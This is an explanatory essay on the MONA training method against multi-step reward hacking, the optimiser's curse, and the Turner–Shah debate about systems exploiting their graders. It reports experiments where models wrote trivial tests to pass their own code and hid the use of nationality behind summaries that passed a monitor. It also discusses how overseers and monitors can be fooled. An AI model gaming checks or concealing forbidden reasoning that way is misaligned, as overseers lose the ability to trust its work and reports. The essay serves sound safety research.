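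The agent still earns a reward for its code, but only the coding step gets the credit. It can react to events, since its policy takes the current situation into account. If an experiment fails, for example, it can try another, but training never credits the first experiment for what happened afterwards.

### What the incentive theorem leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. They prove that MONA removes the incentive to prepare for such a hack.

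The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary training, a path runs from writing easy tests, through an easier coding task, to a high reward for the code. In MONA, easy tests still make the coding task easier, but the reward for the code doesn't count towards writing the tests. So the agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards.

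Under MONA, the agent's action still affects the overseer's approval, so the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer into thinking the action will turn out well.

MONA also can't stop a hack that takes only one step. At the coding step, the agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are often easier to spot, and advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a whole software project counted as one step, the agent could carry out a long series of tricks within that step.

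Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, either. A first step that scores well on its own merits might happen to make a later hack possible. For instance, easy tests may contain fewer mistakes than thorough ones, so an agent rewarded for correct tests could drift towards writing easy ones. A system might also pursue hacks because of tendencies it learned elsewhere in training. Farquhar and colleagues consider finding a hack by accident much less dangerous than deliberately searching for one, but acknowledge that they can't mathematically rule out accidental discovery.

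### Writing tests, then code

The first of three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model far weaker than the best models of 2026. The model had to write ten tests for a simple programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored each test for correctness but ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score depended on the model's own tests, and the researchers kept a better set hidden.

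The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They then trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was writing trivial tests and wrong programs that passed them. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA used Python's built-in sorting function.

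The model earned a higher training reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it did better on the hidden tests with MONA. The overseer never penalised narrow tests, so MONA's advantage didn't depend on anyone noticing the hack.

### Deciding on loans

In the second experiment, the same language model reviewed fictional loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary.

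The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one. If it relied on cash flow, it could earn at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 points on average.

The model trained with MONA scored close to that limit. The model trained the ordinary way scored above it, which should have been impossible without using nationality. The monitor gave almost no penalties in either case. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinarily trained model performed much worse, while the MONA model performed the same. So the ordinarily trained model was still basing decisions on a forbidden factor, even though its summaries passed the check.

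This result is relevant to step scores in general, including those for mathematics. The monitor judged the first step, but ordinary training also reinforced that step when the final decision earned a reward. Training therefore favored first steps that looked acceptable and also helped the model get the forbidden answer.

Farquhar and colleagues checked whether the two steps depended on each other by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy's decisions scored nearly as well as the trained model's. Later the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

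The monitor itself seems to have made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality, but the results were similar. They think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

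The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each step. If pushing one box in took 6 steps, the return would be 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If blocking the camera and pushing both boxes in took 15 steps, the return would be 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. The designers' own scoring, which the agent didn't see, gave 1 point for the first box and took 1 away for the second.

Agents that looked only one step ahead didn't block the camera, while agents that looked further ahead were more likely to. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a distance at which they did well without hacking.

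In another test, the agent began with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep agents from discovering the hack.

The overseer in this experiment had an unusual advantage because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already behaved as they intended. The errors they added were random, unlike those of a person who consistently misunderstands one kind of plan.

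### When approval depends on results

Overseers could forecast more accurately by trying actions out in a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

Reward hacking came back. Changing only the applicant's nationality affected the decisions again, even though the model was still optimising one step at a time and another copy of it made the final decision. The model could now learn from the approval which summaries led to high-scoring decisions, including decisions that scored well because of nationality.

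Approving a plan in advance is not enough to prevent reward hacking over several steps. An overseer who runs the plan in a simulator and approves it if it scores high is still judging the plan by its outcome. The protection comes from the overseer judging whether the plan makes sense to them.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to set approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets approval | What can go wrong |
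|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Rejects good plans that they couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the system continues | Rejects good plans whose purpose they can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The system may steer them into completing a hack |
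| Lets the system finish in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| Lets the system finish in the real world and passes back the rewards | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The third method shows why a more accurate forecast can be worse. Traders in a prediction market might realise that a loan summary will let nationality determine the decision, and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see the prediction and approve the summary without knowing why the predicted reward was high. An overseer therefore has to forecast how good the result will really be, because one who relied on a perfect forecast of the recorded score would approve every hack that works.

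Simulated results can still help with other problems. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers the simulated consequences of an assistant's answers so that they stop rewarding flattery. Flattery can be a one-step hack, and MONA doesn't address one-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to address these by improving the overseer's judgement, because feedback based on consequences can bring back multi-step hacks.

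### A learned overseer

Outside a small grid, designers can't calculate approval from a policy that already behaves perfectly, so they would probably have to train a model to supply it. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in the camera experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026).

Heath first examined the data that Google DeepMind had released. The other two columns below come from those data, so they confirm the original result but aren't a fresh run of the experiment. He then trained two simple models, one to predict whether behaviour would be as intended and the other to predict whether it would be a hack. He calculated the approval by subtracting the second prediction from the first.

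| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with Heath's best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

In about 88% of episodes with the learned overseer, the agent neither hacked nor did the task. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. None of Heath's learned-overseer runs lasted more than 3,072 steps, and he ran most settings only once.

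Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. With more training, this agent might have learned to do the task properly or to block the camera. Its zero hacking rate is therefore weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. Because the agent had so little training, its 11.9% success rate doesn't establish that learned overseers make agents incompetent either.

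### The cost of ignoring results

Even a good overseer will undervalue some good plans. Top players first thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a blunder. Suppose a conventional move wins 55% of games and a surprising one wins 60%, but the overseer thinks the surprising one would win only 40%. MONA would train the system to play the conventional move. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the system could discover the better move by playing many games and learning which move wins more often.

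This is a loss in Go, but it may be worth accepting in tasks where the score can be wrong. Suppose a surprising plan is 5 points better than a familiar one if it is brilliant and 50 points worse if it is a hack. Learning surprising plans from their scores then helps on average only if more than 10 in 11 of them are brilliant.

Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers of early 2025 systems watch for reward hacking and correct it rather than use MONA. They expected watching and correcting to become unreliable as systems grow more capable. They argue that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor can't detect. They suggest that MONA may be needed sooner where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

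Designers can also compromise by letting the system look several steps ahead and relying on approval after that. Looking further ahead usually makes the system more capable and gives it more room to hack, although there are exceptions. In one example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes one worth −91.

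A system trained with MONA can do better than one that copies its overseer. Suppose an expert would choose option A and end up with 5 points, but would get 6 if they started with option B. A system that imitates the expert gets 5. If approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each position, a system trained with MONA chooses B and gets at least 6. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with approval of this kind, MONA always gets at least as much training reward as imitation.

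### Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, thinks the loss of capability could be far greater. He discusses a similar proposal from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and has since noted that the idea is also called MONA. Byrnes calls the loss "potentially infinite" for systems powerful enough to make safety critical, because the approach might leave them unable to do anything significant. He thinks this because he expects such systems to learn somewhat as human brains do, and he says it may not apply to language models.

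His example is a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks for a while and then proposes a step, such as listing the existing designs and the cost of their parts. People sometimes review a proposal before anyone acts on it, and their rating trains only the thinking that led to that proposal.

A supporter of MONA could reply that evaluating a plan is often easier than inventing one. Reviewers can approve a cheap experiment without knowing which sensor design will win, because the result would be useful either way, and the AI can use it to choose its next proposal. This reply is weaker when the most promising idea looks pointless to everyone reviewing it, as Move 37 did.

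Byrnes also questions how much of the process the reviewers see. The AI might think for five hours in a way that nobody can follow and then propose sending an email. The email is a step in the project, but it is also the outcome of those five hours. Reviewers who rate the email are judging the thinking by its outcome, and they reward whatever kind of thinking produces highly rated proposals.

He still accepts that the proposal solves one problem. If the AI has no access to the outside world while it thinks, and training never rewards it for the real consequences of its proposals, training won't gradually reinforce attempts to gain money or influence that happened to improve its results. The AI may still learn to make its proposals look better than they are. Karnofsky argues that this kind of tendency doesn't lead to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively agrees.

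Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree more about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its training rewarded the right behaviour. Byrnes considers this a massive unsolved problem. He argues that hours of private thinking would train an AI to plan ahead, invent strategies and predict its reviewers, all of which it could use to pursue a wrong goal. Karnofsky agrees that this could happen, but thinks it is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding a system for outcomes that nobody intended.

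## What if the plan is designed to please its judge?

Training a system on approval, as MONA does, still rewards it for making its plans look better than they are. Even without any attempt to mislead the overseer, the highest-rated plan is often one the overseer has overrated.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an overseer rates ten equally good plans, and the ratings differ only because the overseer rates some too high and others too low by mistake. The most overrated plan comes top, and anyone who takes its rating at face value will be disappointed. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision-making, named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

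If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the ratings are within one point of the truth. On average, the overseer overrates the top-rated plan of 10 by about 1.5 points, of 1,000 by about 3.2, and of a million by about 4.9. The overseer is equally accurate in each case, but a larger set of plans is likely to include a larger overrating.

The top plan can still be a good choice despite the curse. Real plans differ in quality, so a high rating is usually partly deserved. Suppose the plans' true values also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top plan of 1,000 then has a rating of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, which is half its rating but still much better than an average plan's value.

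Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each plan's rating towards the average before choosing a plan. In this example, halving every rating corrects the expectations and leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when some plans are harder to judge than others.

For instance, suppose 900 familiar plans are worth 0 each, and the overseer's errors in rating them have a standard deviation of 1. Another 100 strange plans are worth −5 each, and the errors in rating them are five times as large. The highest rating for a familiar plan will be about 3.2, and the highest for a strange plan will be about −5 + 5 × 2.5 = 7.5, so the overseer will almost always choose a strange plan. An overseer who knew how unreliable the strange plans' ratings were could discount them more heavily, but a wide search also finds plans that the overseer is wrongly sure about.

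### When a few errors are enormous

Rare but very large errors are more dangerous than ordinary ones. The table uses the same example, with true values and errors that both have a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, one plan in 100,000 also confuses the overseer and gets 20 extra points.

| Plans compared | True value of the top-rated plan | True value if some plans confuse the overseer |
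|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

A set of 1,000 plans has only a 1% chance of including a confusing one. A million plans include about ten, and these rank highest. The overseer is in effect choosing among ten plans again, so nearly all the benefit of the wider search disappears.

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. With a heavy tail, the bonus has no fixed size, and a wider search can keep finding larger errors. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and his co-authors studied training that limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a system and its starting point. They proved that if the errors on the starting system's outputs have a heavy tail, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average rating with an arbitrarily small divergence, yet gain almost no true value.

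For example, suppose the chance of a rating error larger than *t* points is 1/*t*². One output in 100 trillion then gets more than 10 million undeserved points. A policy that produces such outputs once in every 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average rating by more than 1,000 points, yet its divergence from the starting system is only about 0.002. If the ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by only about 0.07 points.

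Kwa and his co-authors also proved that if the errors have a light tail and are independent of the true value, loosening the limit on divergence lets the true value rise as far as it can. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the disaster in their other theorem may not happen with current judges.

But it is a strong assumption that an overseer's errors are independent of a plan's quality, because a hidden danger both makes a plan worse and leads the overseer to overrate it. A scale from 0 to 10 would rule out errors of 10 million points, but several bad plans might still share the top mark with the good ones.

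### Turner's diamonds

So far the overseer's errors have been accidents. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner considers a system that has a reason to look for such errors. Its actor proposes plans, and its grader rates them. The designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce.

Suppose training works exactly as intended and the actor wants only a high rating. An honest plan for making diamonds would be rated well, but a plan that confused the grader into predicting a billion times as many diamonds would be rated higher, even if it produced none. Turner concludes that the actor is aligned to the evaluations and not to diamonds.

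He expects that two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that wanted high estimates of diamond production would not, so he doesn't see its goal as a slightly inaccurate version of wanting diamonds.

Turner makes the same point with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. Value-child cares about doing those things, while evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well.

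Value-child and evaluation-child act alike at first. In a companion post, evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. He starts working a little less and spending more time near the gym. When he becomes much more intelligent, he finds a sequence of scribbles that makes his mental model of his mother give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they don't help him work hard.

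Preventing the actor from tampering with the grader wouldn't solve this problem. The actor could aim for the rating that Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so nobody can tamper with him, but the actor would still look for plans that would fool him.

Turner's argument is about what the trained system wants, not how people trained it. Training can reward a system for high ratings without making it want high ratings, just as a child praised for hard work may come to enjoy the work itself. Turner does not object to using a grader to teach a system to care about diamonds. His argument therefore applies to a system trained with MONA only if the system ends up wanting approval.

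It applies more directly to Christiano's approval-directed agents, which by definition choose the action their operator would rate most highly. Turner expects few misleading options if such an agent chooses from a very small set of actions. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find text that exploits the operator's weaknesses.

One reader objected that some graders are impossible to fool, such as one that gives 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. Turner agreed, but such a grader works only because its designers have already chosen the plan. He thinks the protection disappears when they want a good plan they couldn't have specified themselves, which is one of the main reasons to ask a powerful system for a plan.

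He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. Both numbers are his own judgement, and the post doesn't derive them from data.

### Almost-value-child

In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agrees that a system which searches widely for highly rated plans may exploit the grader's errors. But he doesn't think this is a reason to abandon such systems, because the alternative has a similar problem. Value-child's mother might make a mistake when she tries to give him the right values.

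Shah imagines an "almost-value-child" who values doing challenging things that require hard work. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse. He isn't trying to fool anyone, but he isn't doing what his mother wanted.

The same could happen with diamonds. If the designers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward it, the system may learn to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah says a perfect overseer is unrealistic, but so is instilling exactly the right goal, and he isn't sure which approach would work better in practice.

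Turner replies that values don't have to be perfect. He thinks of a value as something that influences decisions in certain situations. A strange value that took over only when someone saw a particular QR code would probably leave the rest of their life much the same. In a later post, he describes one student who cares slightly more about grades and another who cares slightly more about learning. They make different choices, but both will probably do well at school.

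Shah never claimed values had to be perfect. He agrees that removing one small part of a value may do little harm, but he worries about a system that has learned the wrong value. For example, a system that values pictures of diamonds would use all its intelligence to make pictures. He also says a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor can't exploit its remaining errors.

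Another commenter argues that the two approaches share a problem. A programmer may want diamonds as the programmer understands them, but get diamonds as the grader or the AI understands them. Either way, the AI may find a plan that the programmer would call an exploit. The conflict is easier to overlook when the AI itself holds the wrong value, because the AI isn't trying to fool any part of its own system.

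The two AIs still have different incentives. An actor that wants high ratings benefits from finding another error in the grader, while a system that wants pictures of diamonds has no reason to make its values even worse. But that system has no reason to correct its values either, and it may resist anyone who tries.

Shah sees one advantage in a system that aims at evaluations. If its designers aren't sure whether they want diamonds or sapphires, the overseer can give the highest rating to a plan that helps them decide. Designers who instil a value directly must choose the right gem to reward during training. The advantage holds only if the overseer recognises when a question is still open and the system doesn't find a misleading plan that gets a higher rating.

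### A few plans or all of them

Turner also argues that intelligent planning doesn't require searching through every possible plan. He says he usually considers three plans at most. In the optimiser's curse example with equally good plans, the top-rated plan of three is overrated by about 0.85 points, compared with 4.9 for the top-rated plan of a million.

His story about value-child's first day at school shows how this might work. The child's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, and he predicts that the conversation will distract him in his maths class. He asks another boy about a maths problem and walks away. Because he wants to pay attention in class, he notices a problem and thinks of a way round it, without searching for the plan he would rate most highly.

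Shah doesn't think considering only two or three plans makes a system safe, because something had to produce those plans. Suppose a system privately chooses each of its three plans as the highest-rated of 1,000, using the same flawed ratings. The final choice is then the highest-rated of 3,000, and its rating is about 3.5 points too high.

He considers four reasons a short list of plans might be safe. The plans might closely resemble ones that people have already tried, which he thinks would help for a while, though people will eventually want new kinds of plans. They might come from a safe subset, but then someone has to identify the subset and explain why the system stays within it. They might come from good values, which brings back the problem of instilling those values. Or the selection among plans might have been weak, in which case the system probably isn't very capable.

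Turner answers that a system can think about its own thinking, so one that wants diamonds will try to avoid lines of thought that are likely to trick it into accepting a plan that makes none. He accepts that it can still make serious mistakes. One reader suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and die. Turner agrees this could happen, but says value-child wasn't looking for a plan that would fool him.

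Shah gives a harder case, in which an AI that values diamonds finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities and has to decide whether the results still count as diamonds. Even a tiny saving is worth a lot across its factories, so the AI has a strong reason to look for a definition that allows the impurities. Another commenter replies that the AI also has a reason to keep its current definition, because repeatedly lowering the standard could leave it making things it now considers worthless.

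People can protect themselves in this way, but not reliably. A commenter on the companion post points out that people mostly avoid dangerous ideas, yet some reason their way into cults and crazy ideologies. The commenter adds that a very capable AI might have to consider as many ideas as a whole society does. Turner responds that other people have usually optimised such ideas to win followers, but the commenter thinks many come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions.

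### Can the judge keep up?

A grader that is good enough for today's actor may not be good enough for a smarter one. Designers might therefore improve both together and hope the grader stays ahead, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one.

Turner doubts that this advantage lasts when the actor knows how the grader works. An honest plan for making diamonds is easy to check, but a plan written to exploit the checker's weaknesses is much harder. He advises designers against trying to rescue the arrangement by adding graders or making the grader smarter.

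Charitable funders face a version of this problem. They read proposals from people who want their money, some of whom exaggerate, and they try to make their evaluations harder to exploit. A commenter points out that nobody considers funding doomed for this reason. Turner replies that funders have to deal with the applicants who exist, but that if they were designing a charitable system from scratch, they would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about the funders' ratings.

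Designers may not have such a free choice, because training on ratings could produce a system whose goal is to get good ratings even if nobody intended it. Turner thinks this is unlikely, and Shah also expects most systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals. Both think this would hold even for systems trained with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge.

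This agreement makes the dispute less important for plan-level evaluation in training. Neither researcher expects an evaluation-child to be the usual result. Shah is interested in better judges because they could help people notice when a system has learned the wrong values. Turner wants more research on how each reward changes a system's values.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments can test whether a system aims at the judge's rating or at the result. Ordinary tasks aren't enough, because value-child and evaluation-child act alike until the judge makes a mistake, so researchers have to tell the system about one. For example, they could tell a planning system that its judge gives extra points for mentioning a safety review, even an empty one. A system that aimed only at the rating would add an empty review, whereas one that aimed at safety would carry out a useful review or leave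 it out. One such test would not be conclusive, since a capable system might realise it was being tested.

Researchers can also measure how quickly ratings diverge from quality. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 generally show that models can learn to raise a fixed judge's score without doing better work, as happened with the step scores in Agrawal and colleagues' study. Training on people's ratings carries a similar risk, since people may reward answers that flatter them or merely sound convincing.

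These findings show that judges can be exploited, but they are consistent with both Turner's and Shah's views. A model that writes tidy but wrong proofs may be trying to please its judge, or it may have learned to value tidiness because the judge kept rewarding tidy proofs. Both explanations predict the same proofs unless researchers test the model with a judge that it knows dislikes tidiness.

No current experiment can establish what a superintelligent actor would do to a superintelligent grader. Turner's 90% estimate and Shah's uncertainty on that question are both based mainly on argument.

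### What help for the judge would have to achieve

Several methods aim to help an overseer judge plans that are too complicated for them to assess alone. A second model can write a critique that points out flaws. In a debate, two models argue for and against the plan before the overseer decides. Decomposition divides the judgement into smaller, easier questions.

For plan-level evaluation to work, the overseer has to rate at least one good plan that the system can find above every bad plan that it can find. This doesn't require rating every plan correctly, but average accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

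Suppose an overseer wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. A system that can search through a million bad plans will find about 100 that pass. If a critic catches 99% of these, one is still likely to remain, and the system needs only one. To bring the chance of any bad plan getting through down to 1%, the overseer and critic together would have to approve no more than about one bad plan in 100 million. Limiting the system's search would also help.

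The critic needs an incentive to be honest too. If its reward depends on convincing the overseer, it may invent persuasive flaws in good plans. Its designers would have to check some of its objections independently and penalise it for any that are false.

Debate helps only if a true objection is easier to defend than a false one. In the burning building, a debater could point to the step that opens a gas valve, and the overseer could check the valve's position on a map. The objection would be much harder to defend if an expert needed a month to confirm the danger while the other debater could offer a reassuring explanation in one sentence.

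Decomposition makes each judgement easier, but small errors add up. If an overseer answers 20 questions with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all 20 right is about 82%. The questions also have to cover how the steps work together. In the MONA camera experiment, moving a box could look harmless to anyone who wasn't asked whether the box would block the camera.

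Making a judge more complex doesn't always make it more accurate. In a study of automated grading, RAND found that a single rubric reduced grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points and outperformed more complex methods. In several cases it matched or beat non-experts, with less than a thousandth of the time and money. Automated attempts to improve the grader's instructions often introduced noise or fitted the artificial validation data too closely. These findings are about accuracy, but a more accurate grader may still be easy to fool.

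A better test would let a system search for plans that score well with the help in place. Researchers could take the highest-scoring plans from searches of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 plans, then have independent experts spend much longer examining them. If the ratings kept rising while the experts' assessments stopped improving, the designers would know roughly how many plans a system could search before the judge's ratings became unreliable.

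Experts may miss the same flaws as the judge, so researchers could also ask the system to hide known flaws in some plans and count how many go undetected. Even if every flaw were caught, the result would apply only to systems of similar ability, since a stronger one might hide a flaw that neither the critics nor the experts could find.
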